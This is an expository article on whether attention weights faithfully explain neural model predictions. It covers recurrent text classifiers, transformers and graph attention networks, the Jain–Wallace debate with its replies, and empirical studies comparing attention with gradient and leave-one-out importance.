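# Attention weights as explanations, in language models and in graph and relational models

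## Attention weights in text models and graph models

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines a set of vectors into one by taking their weighted average. The attention weights in this average are non-negative and sum to one, and the network computes them anew for every input. In a text model, each weight belongs to a token (a word or a piece of one). In a model that processes a graph, such as a network of papers that cite one another, each weight belongs to a connection between two nodes. Since a large weight gives its vector a large share of the average, many researchers have shown the weights next to a prediction to explain why the model made it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that practice on text models and rejected it. By 2022, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues described the literature on the dispute as vast in *Is Attention Explanation?*,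 and the same questions have since come up for graph models.

### A recurrent text classifier

To decide whether a film review is positive or negative, a model can first turn each token into a vector. A recurrent network then goes through the tokens in order and updates a running vector at each step. The classifiers in this debate mostly run two such networks, one from left to right and one from right to left, and join their two vectors at each position. The joined vector at position t is the hidden state h_t. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added attention to an encoder of this kind and noted that each state carries information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its position.

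A scoring function compares each hidden state with a query vector Q and returns an attention score s_t. In question answering the query is a vector that represents the question. A classifier with only one text has no such partner, so Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, learned a single query vector during training, and they describe it as a fixed question about which word is informative. Two scoring functions are common. The additive one comes from Bahdanau and colleagues:

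s_t = vᵀ tanh(W₁h_t + W₂Q)

Here v, W₁ and W₂ hold learned numbers, so the score is the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer. The scaled dot-product score needs no extra parameters:

s_t = (h_t · Q) / √m

where m is the length of the vectors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, added the division. If the components of two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance m, and they suspected that large scores push the next step, the softmax, into a range where training barely changes anything. The softmax turns scores into weights, and the rest follows:

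α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

c = Σ_t α_t h_t

ŷ = σ(θ · c)

The vector c is the weighted average, θ holds the learned parameters of the output layer, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. In this model the hidden states also serve as the value vectors, which the attention weights multiply. No one labels which tokens should receive weight, and training adjusts the scoring function and the rest of the model only to improve the predictions.

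An invented example shows the arithmetic. The text is "what a waste", which has three tokens, and each vector has four components. The query is Q = (2, 2, 0, 0), and the score is the scaled dot product, with divisor √4 = 2.

| Token | Hidden state h_t | h_t · Q | Score s_t | Weight α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 |
| a | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| waste | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 |

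The exponentials of the scores are 2.718, 1 and 7.389. They sum to 11.107, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The weighted average is c = (0.910, 0.665, 0.335, 0.090). With an output layer θ = (−2, −2, 1, 0), the product θ · c is −2.815, and the probability of a positive review is about 0.06. If all three tokens had received a weight of one third, the same hidden states would have given 0.21. A heatmap of this prediction would shade "waste" darkest.

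Yang and colleagues compared their model, which has one attention layer over words and another over sentences, with a version that weighted all words and sentences equally. Learned weights raised accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points on their six datasets of reviews and questions.

### Self-attention in transformers

The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced for translation and which now underlies most language models, drops the recurrent network altogether. Every token supplies a query of its own. Three learned matrices turn the vector h_i of token i into a query W_Q h_i, a key W_K h_i and a value W_V h_i, and the layer then compares each query with every key:

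s_ij = (W_Q h_i · W_K h_j) / √d

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

o_i = Σ_j α_ij W_V h_j

where d is the length of the queries and keys. Token i "attends to" token j to the degree α_ij. For a text of n tokens the weights fill an n-by-n table in which each row sums to one. This is self-attention, because queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence.

Each such computation is called a head. The original transformer runs eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own three matrices. The token vectors have length 512, and each head's queries, keys and values have length 64. The layer joins the eight outputs, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the token's existing vector. This addition is called a residual connection. After a rescaling step, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately, again with a residual connection. The encoder,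 the half of the model that processes the source sentence, stacks six of these layers. The formulas don't depend on word order, so the model starts by adding to each token a positional encoding, a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence.

In the decoder, the half of the model that produces the translation, a token must not draw on later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this with a mask that sets the scores of all forbidden pairs to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

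A transformer produces far more attention weights than a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. For a text of 20 tokens, the recurrent classifier produces 20 weights, while six encoder layers with eight heads each produce 6 × 8 × 20 × 20 = 19,200. Attention also has a different role in the computation. A recurrent network mixes the tokens before it applies attention, and the weighted average goes straight to the output layer. In a transformer, attention does the mixing. The weights in the fourth layer apply to vectors that three earlier layers have already mixed, and the output of each head passes through further matrices and layers before any prediction. The residual connection also carries each token's own vector forward without an attention weight. Anyone who wants a single heatmap from a transformer has to pick a layer and a head, or a rule for combining them.

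### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that connect pairs of nodes. In Cora, a widely used dataset in the graph literature, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each node starts with a vector recording which words occur in the paper, and the task is to predict each paper's research topic. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and the task is usually to predict a property of the whole molecule.

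Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier graph models fit one scheme, which they called message passing. At each step every node i collects a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up and updates its own vector:

m_i = Σ_j M(h_i, h_j, e_ij), with j running over the neighbours of i

h_i′ = U(h_i, m_i)

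M and U are learned functions, e_ij describes the edge, and h_i′ is the node's vector after the step. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours, which suits data whose nodes have no natural order. After k steps, a node's vector depends on nodes up to k edges away. A model that classifies nodes predicts each node's class from its final vector. A model that classifies whole graphs also needs a readout, a function that combines the vectors of all nodes.

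The simplest message is the neighbour's vector times a learned matrix and a fixed number. The graph convolutional network, a widely used model of this type, uses 1/√(d_i d_j), where d_i and d_j count the edges at the two nodes. A link between nodes with four and nine edges therefore always counts for one sixth, whatever the nodes contain. The graph attention network, or GAT, of 2018 replaces the fixed number with an attention weight:

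s_ij = LeakyReLU(aᵀ[W h_i ‖ W h_j])

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik), with k running over the neighbours of i and i itself

h_i′ = σ(Σ_j α_ij W h_j), with j running over the same nodes

The sign ‖ means that the two vectors are joined end to end, a and W are learned parameters, LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each component. The score is similar to the additive one in the recurrent classifier. GATv2, a correction from 2022, changes the order of the operations because the 2018 form limits how far the ranking of neighbours can differ from node to node. The softmax includes the node itself, so part of the weight usually goes to that node. Each node has its own softmax, so an edge between i and j has two weights, α_ij and α_ji, which can be very different. The average weight is 0.5 for a paper with one neighbour,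 because the paper itself also counts, and 0.01 for a paper with 99 neighbours.

In many graphs the edges also have types. In a graph of facts about people, for example, one edge may mean "born in" and another "works for". A model can treat the types differently by learning one message matrix per edge type, as in the gated graph network that Gilmer and colleagues describe. Some later models also compute attention over the types.

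### The form the two share

Joshi (2025) explains in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* that self-attention is message passing on a complete graph, where every token is a node and an edge runs between every pair of tokens, including from each token to itself. The message from j to i is α_ij W_V h_j, the aggregation is a sum, and the update is the residual connection followed by the feed-forward network. Joshi had already made this observation in 2020, and *A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs* (2020) used it as the starting point for a transformer that accepts arbitrary graphs.

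Conversely, a graph attention layer is self-attention with a mask that removes every pair of nodes without an edge, just as the decoder's mask removes later words. For example, the three vectors in the table above could belong to three nodes, with Q as the query of the first node, which has an edge to the second but not to the third. The mask would then change the third score from 2 to minus infinity, and the weights would change from 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665 to 0.731, 0.269 and 0.

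In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) relied on this to build four graph models from one standard transformer module, changing little besides the mask and a term added to the scores. The models ranged from one with fixed weights on neighbours only, as in the graph convolutional network, to one with learned weights over all pairs of nodes. Each model with learned weights yields one table of weights per head and layer, as a language model does.

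The match between transformers and graph attention networks is not exact. Joshi writes the graph layer with dot-product scores, but the 2018 GAT used the additive form above and had no feed-forward network after each attention step. A text transformer also gets word order from positional encodings, while a masked graph layer gets its structure from the edges. Both still compute a node's new vector from a weighted average over a permitted set of nodes, which is either all the nodes or a neighbourhood.

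### Heatmaps as explanations, 2014 to 2018

The first attention heatmaps came with the first attention model for translation. Bahdanau and colleagues drew a grid for each of four sentences, with the English source words along one side, the French output along the other, and the brightness of each cell showing the weight. Most of the bright cells lay along the diagonal, except where the languages differ in word order. For "European Economic Area", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", and the weights for the next two French words fell on "Economic" and then "European". When the model wrote "l'" for "the", it also put weight on "man", the noun a translator needs to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that the grids show which source positions "were considered more important" for each output word. A bilingual reader can check such a grid against the known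 correspondence between the words, but classification has no ready-made answer to check the weights against.

The practice of reading attention weights as explanations also spread to classification. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence mentioned a pink coat and a yellow toy, and the second contained the word "blue" in place of "pink". The heatmap showed that the model's attention for "blue" fell on "pink" and not on "yellow", which they took as a sign that the model understood context. They chose their examples by hand from ten random samples per model, and warned that such readings need care because the last hidden state also reaches the output without passing through the attention weights.

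Yang and colleagues were more confident. They wrote that attention "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". Their heatmaps of restaurant reviews highlighted "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible", and they supported these examples with counts over a whole test set. The weights on "good" were mostly low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while those on "bad" showed the opposite trend. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) presented interpretability as the main advantage of *RETAIN*, a model for health records that applies attention to a patient's past visits and to the clinical variables within each visit. They tested it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients and described it as about as easy to interpret as traditional models. Vaswani and colleagues briefly listed greater interpretability as a possible side benefit of the transformer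 and printed a few examples, including two attention heads that seemed to link the word "its" to what it referred to.

Jain and Wallace later observed that claims of this kind had become common, and that one of them had made one himself. They thought the heatmaps relied on the assumption that inputs with high weights are responsible for the output. As far as they knew, nobody had formally evaluated this assumption.

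Graph researchers took the idea of interpreting attention weights from machine translation. "Graph Attention Networks", the paper that introduced GAT, suggested that analysing the learned weights might help with interpretability, citing the translation grids of Bahdanau and colleagues as precedent. It also included a picture of the Cora citation network in which edge thickness showed the attention between two papers, summed over eight heads and both directions. It left interpreting the edges to future work, saying that a proper interpretation would require knowledge of the subject matter.

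## What it means for attention weights to explain a prediction

Whether inputs with high weights are "responsible" for a prediction depends on what we require of an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that many earlier papers had conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

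An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates this with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If researchers asked people which words they would rely on and presented the answers as an explanation of the model, that explanation would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. An odd-looking heatmap is also hard to judge. If it highlights "the" and "a" in a film review, the model may really depend on those words because of an accident in its training data, or the heatmap may misrepresent the model.

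Jacovi and Goldberg invented a harder case, in which a system shades random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People find shaded words more convincing than shaded punctuation, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions with the shading than without it. Yet the shading is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Deleting the shaded words would, on average, change the prediction no more than deleting other content words picked at random.

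Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that neither people's ratings of an explanation nor their performance when using it can measure faithfulness. Someone who could tell by looking whether a heatmap described the model accurately would already understand the model and wouldn't need the heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg also ruled out comparing explanations with correct labels supplied by people, because a faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. To show what is at stake, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation.

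Attention weights differ from the random shading in that the model computes and uses them. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, call this partial transparency, meaning that one component of the model corresponds to something people can understand, a weighting of hidden states. In the example "what a waste" above, the hidden state of "waste" does make up 0.665 of the average. But if the output layer were θ = (−2, 2, 1, 0) instead of (−2, −2, 1, 0), the weights would stay the same while θ · h_t for "waste" would be zero, so the token with the largest weight would add nothing to θ · c. The weights would still describe the averaging step correctly, but they would not show what the output layer did with the average.

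### The argument against attention, premise by premise

Jain and Wallace were asking about faithful explanation, that is, whether the weights show why a model made its prediction. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, they agree with other measures of how much each input matters.
2. If attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, very different weights on the same input lead to correspondingly different predictions.
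3. In recurrent models for text classification, question answering and inference between sentences, neither of these holds consistently.
4. Attention weights in such models therefore do not faithfully explain the predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter call the requirement in step 1 consistency and the one in step 2 exclusivity. If explanation requires both, attention weights that fail either one do not explain the prediction, so anyone defending them as explanations has to answer both steps.

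Testing attention weights for consistency with other measures of importance assumes that those measures are right about the model. Jain and Wallace used gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and leave-one-out importance, which measures how the output changes when one token is removed. They did not regard either as ground truth, and they admitted that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. Still, they thought poor agreement with several such measures should worry anyone who relies on the weights.

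Consistency also presupposes that importance can be divided among tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They identified it as an assumption behind the use of heatmaps in general, but did not endorse it. In "not good", for example, the effect of "not" depends on "good", and a single number for each word can't capture that dependence. Two heatmaps could therefore agree and both fail to show the interaction.

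Exclusivity depends on the idea that the same prediction comes from the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg trace exclusivity to the prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A related assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this second assumption, using the example of sorting algorithms, which can return identical lists by different steps, so faithful explanations of them should differ. The example also weakens exclusivity, because it shows that identical outputs are poor evidence of identical reasoning.

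Exclusivity also assumes that weights inserted by hand count as a rival explanation of a model that computed different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the scoring function was trained together with the rest of the model, and that separating the two removes the link that made the weights look explanatory. Jain and Wallace conceded that the scoring function might be unlikely to produce their substitute weights.

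Step 3 is an empirical claim, and testing it requires deciding how weak a correlation, or how small a change in the prediction, counts as a failure. The claim is also limited to certain models. Jain and Wallace found better agreement in a simple model without a recurrent network, and they left open whether other forms of attention would do better.

### "An explanation; not the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection in principle is to the requirement that an explanation be the only one possible. They write that attention scores "are used as providing an explanation; not the explanation". There may be many ways to combine a model's hidden states into the same prediction, but the model still used one of them.

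In the "what a waste" example, any three weights that sum to one and give θ · c = −2.815 lead to the same prediction. These two equations in three unknowns have a line of solutions, from (0.395, 0, 0.605) to (0, 0.237, 0.763). A review of 179 tokens, the average length in one of the datasets in the dispute, leaves 177 free dimensions, restricted only by the rule that no weight may be negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore found it unsurprising that alternative weights exist, especially for a classifier with two classes, whose output is a single number. In the example, "waste" has the largest weight in every solution because no other token counts strongly towards a negative prediction. The solutions can differ much more when a review has many negative words, or when the recurrent network has spread the same information over many hidden states.

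The strength of the objection depends on which of these is the case. If a review contains both "awful" and "waste" and either would be enough for the verdict, a heatmap that shades only one of them is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace saw this possibility and would want the model to highlight all the plausible explanations, though they allowed that others might accept one that is sufficient. The objection is less convincing for another of their examples, a review in which they could move the weight from "waste" to "was" and get practically the same prediction. The hidden state at "was" may well carry information about nearby words, but a reader of the heatmap would be looking at the wrong word.

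Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what "explanation" means. Some authors use the word for a plausible account that need not be faithful. Under that definition, the existence of other explanations does not count against the one given, and researchers have to ask people whether they find it plausible, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept exclusivity as a well-defined requirement when "explanation" means an understanding of how the model as a whole gets from inputs to outputs. They add that alternative weights should concern anyone looking for the one true, faithful interpretation. They also found the evidence on consistency convincing and did not contest it, so their objection leaves one of Jain and Wallace's two arguments unanswered.

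Later papers disagree about whether the debate is settled. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) presents the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness as the conceptual resolution, while *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) says it is still contested whether attention weights are evidence about a model's behaviour. The distinction clarifies which question people are asking, but answering the question of faithfulness still requires a test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, cites the objection in defence of attention weights over the sentences of a legal case, but also checks how the predictions change when the sentences with the highest weights are removed. The objection shows only that attention weights could be one explanation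 among several, so such a check is necessary to test whether they are.

Grimsley and colleagues raised a more radical objection in 2020, which Bibal and colleagues discuss in their survey. The objection is that a causal explanation requires an intervention that changes attention and leaves everything else unchanged, but the link between attention and output cannot be isolated from the rest of the network. On this view, attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation, whatever experiments find, and researchers should consider non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones. The requirement seems too strict for the recurrent classifier. A researcher can replace the whole set of weights without changing the hidden states or the output layer, even though raising one weight means lowering others because they sum to one.

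### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg object that the argument treats faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation that people can read is simpler than the model and loses information, so it will misrepresent the model on some inputs. A determined critic can find such inputs for any method. If one counterexample is enough to reject a method, every method fails, and the test doesn't help anyone choose between them. They call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for a standard for deciding when a method is faithful enough to be useful. Whether a method meets that standard could depend on the model and the task, so it might be adequate for film reviews but not for question answering. It could also depend on the input, so that users could trust the explanations of some predictions but not others.

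This criticism applies more to the title of Jain and Wallace's paper than to its contents. They reported how strongly and how often the weights failed across many datasets, rather than relying on a single counterexample. But they had no standard for how much failure is too much, and Jacovi and Goldberg left setting one as a challenge to the field. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the substitute measures depend on different assumptions.

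*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that faithfulness comes in degrees but requires that any check be able to refute the explanation. Lyu and colleagues describe many existing tests as necessary conditions. A method that passes them all may still be unfaithful, but each pass is a reason for more confidence in it.

### Why not use saliency methods?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked what attention explanations are for. In most of the papers they discuss, the goal is to find which input tokens mattered most for a prediction, and the implied user is a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose. Some use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a change in a word's vector. Multiplying the gradient by that vector estimates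 how much the word contributed. Other methods pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, or erase words one at a time and record the effect.

These methods typically cover the whole computation from the input words to the output. Attention weights belong to a single step in that computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova conclude that no argument in favour of attention is possible for this goal and this user. They also find the consistency requirement ironic, because if gradients are good enough to judge attention by, a developer could just use the gradients.

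Bibal and colleagues give two replies. The first is that models learn attention for the sake of performance anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations without additional tools. But Bastings and Filippova had already pointed out that gradients are convenient too, since computing one takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. The reply also assumes that the weights can be made to explain predictions, which is the point in dispute. The second reply is that the debate has led researchers to develop forms of attention that explain better. This is a good reason to continue the research, but it does not help a developer who has to choose a method for an existing model.

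Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention more directly in *On explaining with attention matrices*. They argue that the formal arguments against attention in transformers are incorrect, and that one part of the attention matrices, which they call efficient attention, has a causal role in the output. This part has to be isolated first, so even this defence does not cover the raw weights in an ordinary heatmap.

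The challenge is weaker for goals other than the one it names. Bastings and Filippova consider attention's role inside a model a legitimate research topic, and they accept that the weights may be useful to users with other aims. They also acknowledge that saliency has limits. Erasing words can produce texts unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because an important word is missing. Some saliency methods have turned out to be unreliable. And one number per token can hardly explain a deep non-linear model in full, whichever method produced it.

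### Faithfulness as a prediction about interventions

A more exact definition came from Guide Labs, the developer of a language model designed to be interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An intervention is a change such as replacing a token with a mask. An attribution, meaning a set of relevance scores, is faithful if it meets two conditions:

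- **Agreement:** the scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered the altered states that the interventions produce.

In their related definition of an inherently interpretable model, they write agreement as

|Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ

where ℓ_y is the model's raw score for output y before its conversion into a probability, Δℓ_y is the observed change in that score, and Δ̂ℓ_y is the change computed from the relevance scores alone, before anyone runs the altered input.

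An attention weight is not yet a prediction of this kind. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the general point that faithfulness is a form of accuracy and can only be assessed against a definite claim. A heatmap needs a rule that turns its weights into expected changes. The example "what a waste" shows how much depends on the rule. The raw score θ · c is −2.815 for the full text, and removing one token at a time, with the other hidden states unchanged, gives the following values:

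| Token removed | Its weight | θ · c without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.245 | −3.40 | −0.59 |
| a | 0.090 | −3.19 | −0.38 |
| waste | 0.665 | −0.46 | +2.35 |

The weights correctly rank the three tokens by how much removing each one changes the score. The rule "size of change = 3.5 × weight" comes within 0.3 of every value, but it was fitted afterwards to this one text, so the close fit is not evidence that it would work on others. The weights cannot show the direction of the change, because they are never negative. Removing "waste" raises the score, while removing either of the other tokens lowers it. Whether the heatmap is faithful therefore depends on the claim and the tolerance, and the definition requires both to be stated. This gives Jacovi and Goldberg's degrees of faithfulness a precise form, but the definition does not specify which tolerance is good enough.

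The validity condition creates problems for both critics and defenders of attention. Leave-one-out importance does not meet it for an ordinary classifier, which has trained only on complete texts, and Madsen and colleagues fault erasure methods for this reason. They also say that gradients fail the agreement condition, because the effect of a tiny change need not match the effect of removing a word. The saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova recommend are therefore not faithful by default either. Jain and Wallace's exclusivity test would not count as a valid intervention, because inserting weights by hand also puts the model into states that its training never covered. Defenders of attention would still have to name some valid interventions and show that the weights predict their effects, since the definition requires this of any scores. The validity condition also favours models trained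 on masked inputs, which is how Guide Labs trained its own.

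## Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace tested consistency on twelve tasks. Seven were classification tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital record carries the code for diabetes. Four were question-answering tasks, and one was deciding how two sentences relate. Average text length ranged from 8 to 2,188 tokens across the tasks. For each task, Jain and Wallace trained the recurrent classifier described above, then ranked the words of every test text by attention weight, by leave-one-out importance and by gradient.

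To measure leave-one-out importance, they deleted a word, reran the whole model and computed the total variation distance (TVD) between the original and new outputs. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so with two classes it equals the size of the change in either class's probability.

A small change to a word changes the hidden states, which in turn change the attention weights. Jain and Wallace excluded this effect from the gradient by holding the weights fixed, because they wanted to know how the output responds to a word when the model gives it exactly the attention shown in the heatmap. They also discarded the gradient's sign.

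They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. In "what a waste", the weights and the effects of removing each token put all three pairs in the same order, so τ is 1. If the effects of "what" and "a" were swapped, τ would fall to 1/3. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on 70% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

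For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained models with an averaging encoder, in which each hidden state depends on only one word. Attention then weights these states as before. The table gives mean correlations with the attention weights for seven of the tasks, as a range where the classes differ.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
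|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about news (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI 2) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
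| Relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across the twelve tasks, the gradient correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent encoder and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. The recurrent models' weights still had some relation to importance. On IMDB, the correlation was weak but statistically significant for at least 99% of the reviews.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was the cause, because it mixes the words before attention weights them. The formula for the gradient shows why this matters. With the attention weights held fixed, the output responds to the input x_t of word t as follows:

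∂ŷ/∂x_t = σ′(θ · c) Σ_k α_k (θ · ∂h_k/∂x_t)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. In the averaging encoder, word t affects only its own hidden state. The sum then has a single term, which contains α_t as a factor, so a strong correlation is to be expected. In the recurrent encoder, word t can affect all the hidden states, and a word with a tiny weight can have a large gradient through the states of its neighbours. Leave-one-out importance, which lets the weights change, showed the same contrast. Its correlation with attention was about 0.375 higher on average for the averaging encoder.

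Kendall's τ has a weakness: it counts every pair of words equally. A review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs, and in most of them neither word matters much, so their order is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but argued that such noise should also weaken the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance. Yet that correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out importance, with the sentence-pair task the only exception. Noise also wouldn't explain why the correlations were so much higher with the averaging encoder. They left open whether the rankings agree on the few most important words, because it was unclear how many words to compare.

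### Removing hidden states instead of words

If the recurrent network is the problem, attention weights might still rank the hidden states correctly by importance, even though those states no longer stand for single words. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this weaker claim. They removed a hidden state by setting its attention weight to zero, then rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the hidden states would shrink towards zero, and the output layer would receive vectors unlike any from its training.

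In "what a waste", removing "waste" in this way raises the probability of a positive review from 0.06 to 0.39, so the prediction is still negative. It changes only if "what" is also removed.

Serrano and Smith used four datasets with five or ten classes. They based their models on the network of Yang and colleagues, which has a final attention layer over the sentences of a document. They removed the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, another sentence picked at random. The table shows how often each removal changed the predicted class in the models with recurrent encoders.

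| Dataset | Classes | Highest weight removed | Random other weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 10 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (ratings) | 10 | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon (ratings) | 5 | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp (ratings) | 5 | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The highest weight was therefore about two to five times better than chance as a guide. But in at least 85% of cases the model made the same decision without its most heavily weighted sentence. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, since these models usually choose among ten or fewer sentences. They suggested that the evidence is often spread out. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. They also measured how far the whole output distribution moved. Removing the top sentence nearly always had a larger effect than removing another sentence, and in most of the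 exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect.

Their second test removed hidden states one after another until the model's decision changed. A ranking that puts the states that matter at the top should require only a few removals. They compared ranking the states by attention weight, by gradient, by the product of the two, and at random. The gradient measures how the probability of the predicted class responds to a change in each attention weight. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of these 16 models, it needed fewer removals in more than half of all test cases.

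The gradient has an advantage in this comparison because its sign distinguishes states that support the decision from those that oppose it. The gradient order therefore removes the supporting states first and leaves the opposing ones in place, while the attention order removes both. This probably explains part of the gap. However, in 14 of the 24 models, removing the single state with the highest attention weight changed the decision more often than removing the one with the highest gradient.

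The encoder mattered here too. In models that applied attention directly to the words of a document, the decision often changed only after a large part of the text was removed if the encoder was recurrent. It changed much earlier if the encoder mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side. Without any encoder, even less text had to be removed, and the attention order did as well as the gradient order or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's diagnosis and adds to it. When a recurrent network has copied the same evidence into many hidden states, no short list of states can explain the decision, whichever method produces the list.

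Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reported a more favourable result for hidden states. They grouped the states from a test set by attention rank, so that the first group held the highest-weighted state from each text, the second group held the second highest, and so on. For each group they estimated the mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much knowing the state reveals about the prediction. They then compared the groups' order by mutual information with their order by attention weight, using a version of Kendall's τ in which the top ranks count more. The average τ was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention. Additive attention on a recurrent encoder, the combination in most of Jain and Wallace's experiments, reached 0.92.

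These numbers are compatible with Serrano and Smith's because they describe ranks across a whole dataset, while Serrano and Smith's describe single predictions. The most heavily weighted states can be the most informative as a group even if many individual heatmaps have the order wrong. Removing a state also changes little if several other states carry the same information. But Wen and colleagues found that the ranking became unreliable when the weights were close together. When they replaced the softmax with a function that tends to spread the weights further apart, τ rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 models. Both studies suggest that small differences in shade on a heatmap mean very little.

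### Disagreement among the other measures

To find out whether the other measures deserve to serve as the standard, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked whether five newer methods agree even with one another:

- LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on the way from an empty input to the real one.
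- DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the text with its activity on a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate the Shapley value, a way of dividing a result fairly among its contributors. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT.

They applied all five to a recurrent classifier like Jain and Wallace's and to DistilBERT, a small transformer, on two sets of film reviews and three tasks with pairs of texts. For the transformer, they merged the attention weights of all layers into one score per token. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives the average agreement between methods. On the recurrent model, the five methods had a mean τ of 0.43 with one another, excluding each SHAP method's comparison with the method it builds on. Their mean τ with attention was 0.18. On DistilBERT,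 the five methods agreed less with one another (0.11) than with attention (0.17).

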